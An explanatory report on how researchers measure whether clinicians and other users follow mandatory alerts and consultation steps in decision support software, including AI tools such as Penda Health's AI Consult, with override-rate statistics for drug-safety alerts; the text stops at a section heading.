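# Whether mandatory warnings and consultation steps in AI decision support are followed

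## What counts as a mandatory warning or consultation step?

A decision support tool is software that gives a person advice, a score or a warning and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors, judges, social workers, police officers and insurance staff use such tools. Many tools come with a mandatory step, which is an action that the software, a policy or a law requires of the user before or while deciding. The user may have to open the tool, click past a warning, type a reason for disagreeing, or check the output before relying on it. Most of the examples come from hospitals, because the electronic records doctors use to write prescriptions have carried such warnings for decades.

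*Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) discusses one such warning. A hospital was discharging a 33-year-old man with epilepsy, who was supposed to take 500 mg of the anti-seizure drug phenytoin once a day. The resident writing the prescription did not know the electronic record well and failed to notice that it filled in "three times daily" by default. The dose was so far above normal that it set off an alert, but the resident overrode it and the prescription went out. The patient took three times the intended dose for two days, until his mother noticed that he had difficulty walking and contacted the medical team. The harm was temporary.

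The resident followed the warning step if it only required a response to the alert. If it required reading the warning and comparing the dose with the plan, the resident probably did not follow it, since the resident's own discharge note gave the right frequency and a comparison would have exposed the mistake. If it required changing the order, the resident certainly did not follow it. People who work in the same hospital can disagree about which of these matters. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators counted an alert as a success if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment and improve outcomes.

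### What the tools do

*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional clinical tool as software that matches one patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and presents a recommendation to the clinician, who decides. In a rule-based tool, people write the knowledge in advance as IF-THEN statements, such as "IF the daily dose exceeds a limit, THEN show a warning." A machine-learning tool derives its output from statistical patterns in data, and the user may be unable to see why it gave a particular score. A language-model tool can take written case notes as input and write its advice in sentences.

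*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools used by Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. The early tool put decision trees into the electronic record and gave reminders for some common conditions, but clinicians met many situations that its rules didn't cover. The later tool, AI Consult, sends the visit notes, a summary of clinical guidelines and some example responses to a general-purpose language model, which returns a colour for severity, a rationale, and an action for the clinician to consider.

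The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, explains which software is exempt from regulation as a device. Among other conditions, the software must not replace or direct the professional's judgement, and it must let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions fails the second condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The exemption therefore depends on the professional weighing the advice, and a click is poor evidence that they have done so.

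### The kinds of required step

Consulting a tool means opening it or querying it before deciding, and the consultation rate is the share of eligible decisions in which users do so. In the first language-model version of Penda's AI Consult, consultation was voluntary. A clinician clicked a button during the visit and chose an area for feedback. Penda then rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically whenever a clinician finishes typing in a key field, such as diagnosis or medications, and moves on. Clinicians no longer had to remember to consult the tool, but they could still ignore its feedback.

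The rebuilt AI Consult shows a green tick when the model finds no concern and a yellow bell, which the clinician may open or ignore, when the concern is moderate. Only a red result carries a mandatory step, because it appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. This pop-up is an interruptive alert, a warning that stops the user's work until the user dismisses or answers it. The acknowledgement is the recorded click or entry. It shows that the warning came up and that the user dismissed it, but not that the user read it.

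By contrast, the prescribing system at the Seoul hospital in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) provides decision support with no mandatory step. As the doctor types an order, a message appears beneath it in a colour that marks its seriousness, and the doctor can carry on without responding.

Some alerts prompt users for a reason when they decline the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* is about an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors who did not want to prescribe could choose from reasons such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" or "will discuss with patient". A reviewer can learn more from a stated reason than from a click alone, provided the user chose the reason because it was true rather than because it was listed first.

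Other steps bring in a second person. For instance, a prescriber may have to speak to a pharmacist or a specialist before an order goes through. Some steps instead require somebody to check the tool's output against other evidence before anyone acts on it. The EU's AI Act combines both for remote biometric identification, the use of AI to recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The oversight rules do not bind anyone yet; the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which they apply to such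 systems.

### Steps in software and steps on paper

A soft stop is an interruptive alert that the user can get past by acknowledging it or giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the action unless the user changes it or gets outside approval. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses the terms in roughly this way, with a call to a pharmacist as an example of what might release a hard stop. AI Consult's red pop-up is a soft stop by this definition, since the clinician can acknowledge it and leave the treatment unchanged.

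Papers use terms such as "soft stop" and "hard stop" differently. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of tools that include alerts against unnecessary scans, uses "soft stop" only for alerts that demand a reason, and classes alerts that need only an acknowledgement as passive. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any alert the prescriber must respond to before moving on. A pop-up with a compulsory yes-or-no question would be a hard stop by that definition, even if both answers let the order through. Anyone comparing trials of hard stops therefore has to check what each alert allowed the user to do next.

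The North Carolina paper also shows how a legal duty becomes a software step. A state law, the STOP Act, limits opioid prescribing, and health care administrators put the limits into practice partly through prompts in the electronic record. Some prompts linked to the legislation, some warned that an order was over the limit, and some had the prescriber tick yes or no to being in compliance with the Act. Ticking yes completes the last kind of prompt, but the law applies to the prescription itself, so someone would still have to check the prescription to know whether it was lawful.

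Under Article 14, the company that supplies a high-risk AI system can build oversight measures into it, identify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out, or do both. The difference matters for compliance because software can stop a user who skips a step, but only if the step involves something it can detect, such as a click, text in a box or a colleague's login. A policy or law can require careful independent judgement, but does not itself stop a user who leaves it out.

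### From trigger to correct action

Much of the confusion over whether people follow these steps comes from treating a sequence of six stages as a single event.

1. **Triggered.** The situation arises in which the step is due, and the software or the rule calls for it.
2. **Seen.** The warning or the requirement comes to the user's notice.
3. **Acknowledged.** The user makes the required click, entry or signature.
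4. **Considered.** The user weighs the advice against what else is known about the case.
5. **Acted on.** The user changes the decision in the way advised.
6. **Acted on correctly.** The resulting decision is right for this case.

A warning may never reach the user. Sutton and colleagues describe a tool meant to ensure that patients received vaccines after spleen removal. The alert depended on the operation appearing in the patient's problem list, a summary of current and past conditions. Many records did not list the operation there, so the doctors treating those patients received no alert.

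In a 2013 case, a user completed the early stages but failed a later one. A hospital gave a 16-year-old 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one, although the order had set off an alert. According to the physician Robert Wachter, as reported in the ophthalmology magazine EyeWorld, the admitting doctor was busy with other sick children, took the alert for another irrelevant interruption, and clicked out of it. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, adds that colleagues had told the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". She saw and acknowledged the warning but did not consider it, so a log that stopped at the acknowledgement would show the step as completed.

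The later stages also have gaps. In the kidney disease study, doctors sometimes accepted the recommended drug order inside the alert but never signed it, so no prescription resulted. A count of accepted alerts would include those cases.

It can also be hard to tell whether a user who acted on a warning did so correctly. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reproduces the notes from one visit in which a clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. The patient's blood count also showed anaemia with unusually small red cells, but the diagnosis did not mention it. AI Consult pointed out the omission, named iron deficiency and chronic disease as possible causes, and suggested considering iron studies. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. OpenAI presents this as a good catch, and it probably was. But the final notes list the same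 two tests as the first version, so the clinician seems to have settled on one of the suggested causes without the suggested test. That may have been reasonable for this patient, but someone would have to review the case to know.

### Refusing the advice

A user can complete the step and still reject the advice. For example, a doctor might see the blood pressure alert, think that a single high reading may be misleading, and decide to measure again before prescribing. This doctor has completed the step by considering the advice, and has stopped after the first four stages for a good reason. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation.

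The usual definition of an override covers both the doctor who waits for a second reading and the doctor who clicked past the antibiotic warning. *On the alert*, a paper from a European workshop on prescribing alerts, defines an override as going ahead without adjusting or cancelling the prescription, and Cha and colleagues use nearly the same test. The override rate, the share of displayed alerts after which the user went ahead without the advised change, therefore counts the two doctors together. An inappropriate override is one that expert reviewers judge to have been wrong for that case. Baysari, whose example was a harmful override, also writes that overriding is often entirely appropriate, because many alerts are technically valid but clinically irrelevant.

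### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts that comes from receiving many of them, or many irrelevant ones. Users begin to dismiss them all, including the few that matter. How quickly this becomes dangerous presumably depends on the alerts' positive predictive value, which is the share of them that point to a real problem. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* calls alert fatigue poorly understood and inconsistently measured, and notes that researchers have mostly inferred it from overrides and response times. It is circular to explain a high override rate by alert fatigue if that same rate is the evidence for the fatigue.

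Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The FDA guidance distinguishes two resulting errors: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because no prompt appeared. A clinician who sees AI Consult's green tick and stops looking for problems risks the second error. A user with automation bias may also acknowledge and act on every alert without considering the advice, and still look perfectly compliant.

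The same person can be prone to both. The resident in the phenytoin case left the record's default frequency unchanged, which is at least close to automation bias, and then dismissed the record's warning about the resulting dose.

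## How do researchers measure whether a step was followed?

Most of the evidence about mandatory steps comes from software logs. A typical log records when an alert appeared, which button the user pressed and what the user ordered afterwards. Researchers can get very different compliance figures from the same log, depending on which of the six stages they count and what they divide by.

In a hypothetical hospital log, an interruptive alert advising a lower dose appears 1,000 times. Doctors acknowledge every alert and lower the dose after 300 of them. The hospital also runs the alert on a matched set of cases without showing it to anyone, and doctors lower the dose in 20% of those cases. Expert reviewers judge 400 of the 700 overrides appropriate.

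| Measure | Formula | Data source | Invented log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement rate | Acknowledgements ÷ alerts shown | Alert log | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100% |
| Acceptance rate | Alerts followed by the advised change ÷ alerts shown | Alert log and orders | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |
| Override rate | Alerts not followed by the advised change ÷ alerts shown | Alert log and orders | 700 ÷ 1,000 = 70% |
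| Inappropriate overrides per alert | Overrides that reviewers judge wrong ÷ alerts shown | Expert review | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |
| Net effect | Acceptance rate − rate of the same change without the alert | Log and comparison group | 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points |

The hospital could correctly report full compliance, and a critic could correctly reply that doctors overrode 70% of the alerts. Neither figure measures how many decisions the alert changed, which was only about 100 in 1,000.

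### Consultation and acknowledgement

Researchers calculate the consultation rate by dividing the number of consultations by the number of eligible decisions. They get the number of consultations from the usage log, which shows when users opened the tool. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used the first, voluntary version of AI Consult in about 60% of visits. The number of eligible decisions can be harder to get. If a policy requires a tool only for high-risk cases, and its users decide which cases are high-risk, then someone who skips the tool may also never record that the case was eligible.

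Clinicians may also open a tool without using it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 non-interruptive alerts that primary care doctors had opened. The doctors went straight from the alert to the patient's record in 34% of cases. They did so for 55% of alerts that recommended a medication and 28% of alerts that only gave information, some of which presumably needed no action.

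The acknowledgement rate is even less informative when the software won't let users continue without a click, because it will be close to 100% whatever they think of the alert. It becomes informative only if users have another way to proceed. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied an alert that offered such a choice at a Singapore hospital. It prompted doctors to reconsider whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. They could order its removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert, and they dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts.

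### Acceptance and overrides

Acceptance and override rates add up to 100% only if researchers count every alert as one or the other, and they do not all divide the alerts the same way. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, from the Mayo Clinic, counts an alert as overridden when the user neither accepted nor acknowledged it. By that definition, the invented log contains no overrides, because the doctors acknowledged every alert.

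Some systems don't record how users respond to alerts, so researchers have to infer it. Yoo, Lee and colleagues did this in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020), which studied a Korean emergency department where alerts appear inside the order form. They counted a dose alert as overridden if the doctor left the dose-related parts of the order unchanged, and a drug-interaction alert as overridden if the doctor ordered both drugs. Two clinicians checked a sample by hand, and the rules matched their reading 95% of the time. However, under these rules, a doctor who orders both drugs and arranges careful monitoring still counts as having overridden the alert.

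The choice of denominator can matter more than the definition. The Singapore catheter alert reappeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until somebody answered it, and it appeared about 35 times per patient. If a doctor dismisses such an alert nine times for each patient and answers it the tenth time, the dismissal rate is 90% per alert, but the completion rate is 100% per patient. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports how many times a smoking alert fired for each time staff completed it. Across seven cancer clinics, this ranged from 1.0 to 12.7, so completion per alert ranged from 100% down to 8%.

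Researchers can also ignore the clicks and check whether the problem behind the alert goes away. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* applied this method to 11,428 hospital alerts, of which 56% later disappeared. The figure was 81% for drug interactions and 48% for duplicate prescriptions. The method counts a warning as followed if a doctor dismisses it, then reconsiders and changes the prescription an hour later. It also counts a warning as followed if a course of tablets simply ends. Penda's left-in-red rate is similar because it is based on the tool's last output, not on the click.

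When a language model drafts text, leaving the draft unedited is the closest equivalent to accepting advice. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, point out that light editing can mean either that the draft was accurate or that nobody looked at it closely. High acceptance of any tool's advice has the same two possible explanations.

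### How long the alert stays open

Time to dismissal is how long an alert stays open before the user closes it. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Users closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. In Singapore, doctors dismissed 72.5% of the catheter alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one. The catheter alert included a sentence of about 18 words on infection risk, which takes four or five seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so in most cases the doctor can't have read it before closing the alert.

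Doctors who dismiss an alert quickly may not need to read it or reconsider their decision. Someone who has met the same alert fifty times knows its text, and someone who decided this morning that the catheter should stay has no reason to decide again each time the record opens. In Singapore, the average handling time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth, which fits growing familiarity as well as growing inattention. Wang and colleagues favour habit as an explanation, because doctors with a stronger record of dismissing the alert were more likely to dismiss the next one. A dismissal in under one second is unlikely to be a fresh decision about the patient, though it may repeat an earlier one.

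Response time doesn't distinguish compliance from refusal either. At Duke, inpatient users took a median of 2.2 seconds to accept an alert and 2.5 seconds to cancel one. Alerts that required a typed or menu response stayed open for 7.1 seconds, but choosing and typing take time even for someone who isn't thinking about the patient. A long response time may also mean that the user turned to another task, so Elias and colleagues excluded times over ten minutes. They could not determine whether the time spent on an alert was related to a change in care.

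### The reasons users give

When users must give a reason for overriding an alert, researchers can check the reason against the patient's record. The accuracy rate is the share of checked reasons that the record supports. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) used this method in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* to study warnings about serious drug interactions in primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. Prescribers had to pick a reason from a short list before they could continue.

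In 121 of the overrides that the researchers checked, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the record showed the monitoring in only 43 of them (35.5%). Prescribers who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. When prescribers chose "patient has already tolerated combination", the patient had been on the newer drug long enough for the claim to be plausible in 81% of cases. Unlike a claim about the past, a promise can be sincere when the prescriber makes it and still not be kept, so the check on promises measures follow-through more than honesty. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and others may keep their promises more often.

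Researchers may learn little from the reasons users type when they override an alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reported that users in two Saudi hospitals typed a reason for 13,461 overrides, and 68% of the entries were meaningless, such as a single letter or a random string. Users gave no reason for 38% of overridden alerts. For another 43%, they selected "physician approved override", which only restates that the alert was overridden.

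A user who records no reason for an override may still have had one. The Boston prescribers chose "other" and typed nothing for 80 overrides. Slight and colleagues found a possible justification in the notes for 70 of them.

### Expert review

Only expert reviewers can tell a sensible override from a dangerous one. Inappropriate overrides can be reported as a share of all alerts or of all overrides, and the two rates are easy to confuse. In the invented log, reviewers judge 300 overrides inappropriate, which is 30% of the 1,000 alerts but 43% of the 700 overrides.

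The result depends on the reviewers' criteria. In the Boston study, a panel of physicians and pharmacists classed 158 of 496 overrides as inappropriate, largely because of the risks of particular drug combinations. Criteria like these are easy to apply consistently, but they may miss a patient for whom the risk was worth taking. Reviewers who read the whole record can take more into account, but only if it was written down.

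Researchers often have two people review the same cases and report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when the reviewers agree perfectly. A second reviewer in Boston re-examined 80 records to see whether prescribers had done what they said, and kappa was 0.84. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies.

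There is some evidence that reviewers can tell which overrides are more likely to be harmful. CRICO, an insurer of Harvard's hospitals, summarises an intensive-care study in which overrides judged inappropriate were six times as likely as those judged appropriate to be associated with potential or definite harm from a drug. This evidence would be weaker if the reviewers knew about the harm when they made their judgements. Reviews of overrides also leave out accepted alerts, some of which may have given bad advice, so researchers cannot use them to calculate the share of all alerts that users handled correctly.

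### Watching users and asking them

Eye tracking comes closest to measuring whether a user saw a warning. Researchers usually count fixations, which are brief pauses of the gaze, on a given part of the scene. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, fitted 19 intensive-care doctors with camera glasses and had them treat a mannequin with the help of a fictional AI system. The doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when the advice was safe, so they apparently noticed that something was wrong. The number of fixations had no clear relation to how far they followed the advice, though 19 people are too few to rule out a modest one. Eye tracking can show that a doctor looked at a recommendation, but not what the doctor thought of it.

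The method is also difficult to use on a ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors went through two rounds of calibration and then wore a laptop in a backpack. Filming real patients and staff would raise privacy problems.

An observer taking notes needs less equipment and can see circumstances that a log leaves out. Penda's staff shadowed clinicians and found that slow computers were delaying AI Consult's feedback. But observation is slow, and people may behave better when watched. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, from an English hospital, covered 119 alerts. Its researchers acknowledge that the observers may have affected the prescribers, and they did not check whether different observers would have recorded the same thing.

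Surveys are cheaper still, but they measure what people believe or are willing to admit about their habits. In *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, clinicians at the US health provider Kaiser Permanente reported accepting alerts about cost, safety and routine preventive care almost equally often (average scores of 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4). They may have treated the three alike, or they may have reported a general attitude to alerts. In the eye-tracking study, doctors' ratings of how useful they found the AI's explanations did not correlate with how much they had looked at them, which is some reason for caution about self-reports. Surveys are better for finding out why people dislike an alert than for estimating how often they follow it.

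### What users would have done anyway

An acceptance rate includes users who would have made the advised change without the alert. An alert that recommends what good doctors already do can therefore have a high acceptance rate and no effect. In the invented log, doctors lowered the dose 300 times after an alert, but the background cases suggest they would have done so about 200 of those times without one.

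One way to measure the influence of advice is to record the decision before the advice appears. Nagendran and colleagues asked doctors for a dose, showed them the AI's recommendation and asked again. They then calculated the AI's influence as (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose). A doctor who starts at 100 ml, sees advice to give 200 ml and settles on 150 ml scores 0.5. The score is undefined when the initial dose equals the advised one, which is appropriate because the advice had nothing to change. But asking for an initial answer adds a step that ordinary practice doesn't have, and people may stick to an answer they have just committed to.

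Shadow mode avoids this by running a tool and logging its output without showing it to users. Researchers can then see what users did in the cases where an alert would have appeared. Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, used a silenced alert this way at a Detroit health system. The alert fires when someone orders an antibiotic other than the recommended drug for sinusitis, or a course longer than five days. It ran silently from April to August 2024, when 7% of patients received the recommended treatment. It was visible during the same months of 2025, when 30% did, an apparent net effect of 23 percentage points.

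The two groups were still a year apart, and other things may have changed in that time. As a partial check, the researchers looked at treatments that the alert did not mention, such as nasal sprays. Their use rose only from 66% to 71%, a difference that could be due to chance, which suggests that sinusitis care had not improved in general. This check can't rule out a change that affected only antibiotics, such as a separate campaign about them.

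Researchers can use shadow mode to answer this kind of question, but they mostly use it to test whether a model is accurate. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations, which overwhelmingly reported technical measures of performance. Few dealt with how people interact with the tool. A silent run alone also cannot show what effect an alert has, because nobody receives it.

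Randomisation deals with differences between the groups by letting chance decide who sees the alert. Penda combined it with shadow mode, giving AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic and running the tool silently for the others. The silent run provided the only record of when the second group would have received an alert.

Comparing only the visits that set off an alert can be misleading. Clinicians who could see AI Consult's output triggered fewer red alerts as the study went on, presumably because they had learned to avoid the easier mistakes. Their remaining alerts may have involved harder cases than the alerts in the silent group, whose clinicians couldn't see the output. Comparing all eligible visits, with or without an alert, avoids this problem.

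Researchers also have to choose whether to randomise patients or whole clinics. If they randomise patients, a doctor may learn from the alerts on some patients and treat the others differently, which makes the alerts look less effective than they are. Randomising clinics prevents most of this but requires more clinics. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support, of which 55 randomised groups such as clinics. In 47 of the trials, the hospital also took other measures, such as training staff, so the results may be partly due to those measures.

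A net effect also has a margin of error. If the silent set in the invented log also held 1,000 cases, all independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 10-point effect would run from about 6 to 14 points. Real alerts are not independent, because the same doctors receive many of them. In Singapore, differences between doctors accounted for 72% of the otherwise unexplained variation in dismissals. A thousand alerts sent to twenty doctors therefore provide much less information than if each had gone to a different doctor.

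### Measuring alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is harder to measure than an override because it is a change in the user. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews to find out how researchers identify it. Only one review gave an explicit criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present, and that review used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Chen and colleagues found a measure of alert fatigue in only 14 of 96 trials that used alerts.

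Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences on users' attention. A response is appropriate if it is right for the patient, whether it is an acceptance or an override.

Tracking the rate of appropriate responses could be better than watching the override rate, as the invented log illustrates. If all 300 acceptances were right, they and the 400 appropriate overrides would make 700 appropriate responses, or 70%. If the doctors then stopped reading the alerts but still accepted 300 in every 1,000, more or less at random, about 180 of the acceptances would be right, because 60% of the alerts deserve acceptance. About 280 of the 700 overrides would also be right. The override rate would still be 70%, but the rate of appropriate responses would fall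 to 46%. Researchers using the proposed measure would detect the change, and they would not mistake consistently sensible overrides for fatigue.

As Ray and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet tested it. A test would be expensive because experts would have to judge accepted and overridden alerts repeatedly over months. Distrust of a tool that had made mistakes could also cause a fall, and would need a different remedy from too many alerts.

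Finding a baseline may be the biggest difficulty. A hospital that has used alerts for twenty years has no period before fatigue to compare with, and staff who were already fatigued when measurement began, and stayed that way, would show no decline. Measuring decline should work better for a new alert, but researchers would have to start early. When Duke introduced a blood pressure alert, the median time users spent on it fell from 10 seconds to 6 by the third month.

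## How often do prescribers override drug-safety alerts?

Prescribers override most drug-safety alerts. Two reviews put the average override rate for drug-interaction alerts at about 80% and 90%, and a few hospitals report rates above 95% for allergy alerts or for drug alerts as a whole. Whether this is a safety problem depends on how many of the overridden alerts gave good advice, which fewer studies have examined.

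### How the software checks an order

When a doctor enters a prescription, the ordering software checks it against a database of rules. An interaction rule names two drugs and a level of severity. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, describe the system at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The software looks for any other drug on the patient's orders within seven days before or after the new one. If the rules class the pair as "very severe", a pop-up appears, and the doctor can continue only by typing a reason and confirming it with a password. A "severe" pair produces a pop-up that doesn't require a reason. Milder interactions appear in an information bar that the doctor may ignore.

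The Boston primary care system that Slight and colleagues studied had about 5,000 drug-interaction rules. Life-threatening drug pairs triggered a hard stop, which required the prescriber to discontinue the interacting drug before proceeding. Pairs likely to cause serious injury triggered only a soft stop.

Allergy rules compare the new drug with the allergies in the patient's record. Topaz, Seger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of match in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*. An exact match means the record lists an allergy to the same drug, and a group match means it lists an allergy to a drug from the same family. A cross-sensitivity match means it lists an allergy to a drug from a different family that sometimes provokes the same reaction, such as penicillin when the new drug is cephalexin.

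Dose rules set a limit for each drug. Some systems adjust the limit to the patient, but others lack the data to do so. The Seoul system studied by Yoo and colleagues does not use laboratory results, so it cannot account for a patient's kidney function.

Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) found in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* that most allergy checkers apply rules from a vendor or from the hospital's own staff. The basic ones don't check whether the patient has taken the drug without a reaction since the allergy was recorded.

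Drug alerts are the largest body of evidence on required acknowledgement, because hospitals have used them for decades and the software logs each response. However, a fixed list of drug pairs has little in common with a language model that reads case notes. Two Boston hospitals recorded nearly 930,000 inpatient allergy alerts in ten years. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts of all types in two Saudi hospitals, where inpatient staff received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered. Inpatient and outpatient staff together overrode 95% of the alerts.

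### Override rates for interactions, allergies and doses

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of interaction alerts. The pooled override rate, a weighted average across studies, was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The review is a preprint submitted to *JMIR Human Factors* in November 2025, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

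An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), pooled 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90% (confidence interval 85% to 95%). It also reported an I² of 100%, which means that chance explains practically none of the variation between the studies. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular hospital, and the confidence interval shows only the uncertainty about the average, not how far hospitals lie from it.

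For other types of alert, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode 46% to 91% of allergy alerts and 82% to 97% of dose alerts. The review gives 46.2% as the lowest overall rate in any study, but this is probably an error, because it attributes the figure to a study led by Karen Nanji for which Becker's Hospital Review reports 73.3%.

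Some hospitals fall outside these ranges. In the Seoul emergency department, where alerts don't interrupt, doctors overrode 65% of dose alerts, 66% of interaction alerts and 52% of allergy alerts. At the high end, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports a 98% override rate for 850,672 drug alerts in the same year, but this only partly reflects prescribers' decisions because pharmacists saw more of those alerts than any other group.

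### Why the rates vary so much

Much of the variation in override rates comes from which alerts researchers count. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system stopped 97% of orders that set off a mandatory alert, 54% of those that set off a warning, and 1% of those that set off a reminder. A study of this hospital would therefore report an override rate of about 3% if it counted only mandatory alerts, 99% if it counted only reminders, and 67% if it counted all alerts.

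Hospitals also set different thresholds for showing an alert. Slight and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors overrode 89% of high-severity interaction alerts, and say its threshold was too low. In their own study, prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts at a hospital group that had spent years removing false alarms from its rules. The share of alerts accepted was nearly four times as high as in the earlier study.

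Override rates also vary by setting and patient. At one hospital in the review by Poly and colleagues, doctors overrode 94% of alerts about contraindicated drug pairs in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. In Seoul, the override rate was 57% for the most severely ill patients, 69% for the least ill, and 86% for people who had come in with a cut. Observers on English cardiology wards saw prescribers override 69% of alerts, according to *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*.

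The range for inappropriate overrides is wider still, partly because reviewers apply different criteria. The Boston panel initially approved 338 of its 496 overrides, but in 124 of those the patient's record did not support the prescriber's reason. A stricter panel could have counted these as inappropriate too, raising the inappropriate share from 32% to 57%. At Leuven, pharmacists reviewed overrides and advised the doctor to change the prescription in 3.2% of cases. This may well be the source of the lowest figure in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues. A pharmacist who decides not to contact a busy doctor applies a more lenient test than a panel that checks overrides against a list of dangerous combinations.

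### Changes over time

The longest series comes from the two Boston hospitals, where prescribers overrode 83.3% of common allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The share they accepted therefore fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. Earlier studies at one of the hospitals found override rates of about 50% in 1995 and 80% in 2002, so most of the increase probably came before 2004. Légat and colleagues cite a study in which the override rate rose from 69% in 2001 to 81% in 2006, though it covered only 105 alerts in the first year and 420 in the last.

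Topaz and colleagues suggest that growing alert fatigue explains the rise in overrides. That is plausible, but the rate could also have risen because more of the alerts were repeats. In their data, prescribers overrode 77% of first-time alerts and 90% of repeats. Repeats could accumulate as patients return with old allergy entries still in their records, and the override rate would then rise even if doctors paid as much attention as before. Several inpatient doctors said they did not know their patients well enough to delete an allergy, which would keep old entries in place.

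The mix of drugs triggering allergy alerts also changed. Opioids caused about a third of the alerts at one of the hospitals in the late 1990s and nearly half in the 2004–2013 data. But prescribers overrode opioid alerts only about five percentage points more often than other allergy alerts, so the change in mix can explain only a small part of the increase.

Not every alert follows this pattern. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 40% of them in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. These alerts apply to few patients and depend on each patient's own test results, which may be why the override rate was no higher in 2024 than in 2020.

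### The reasons prescribers record

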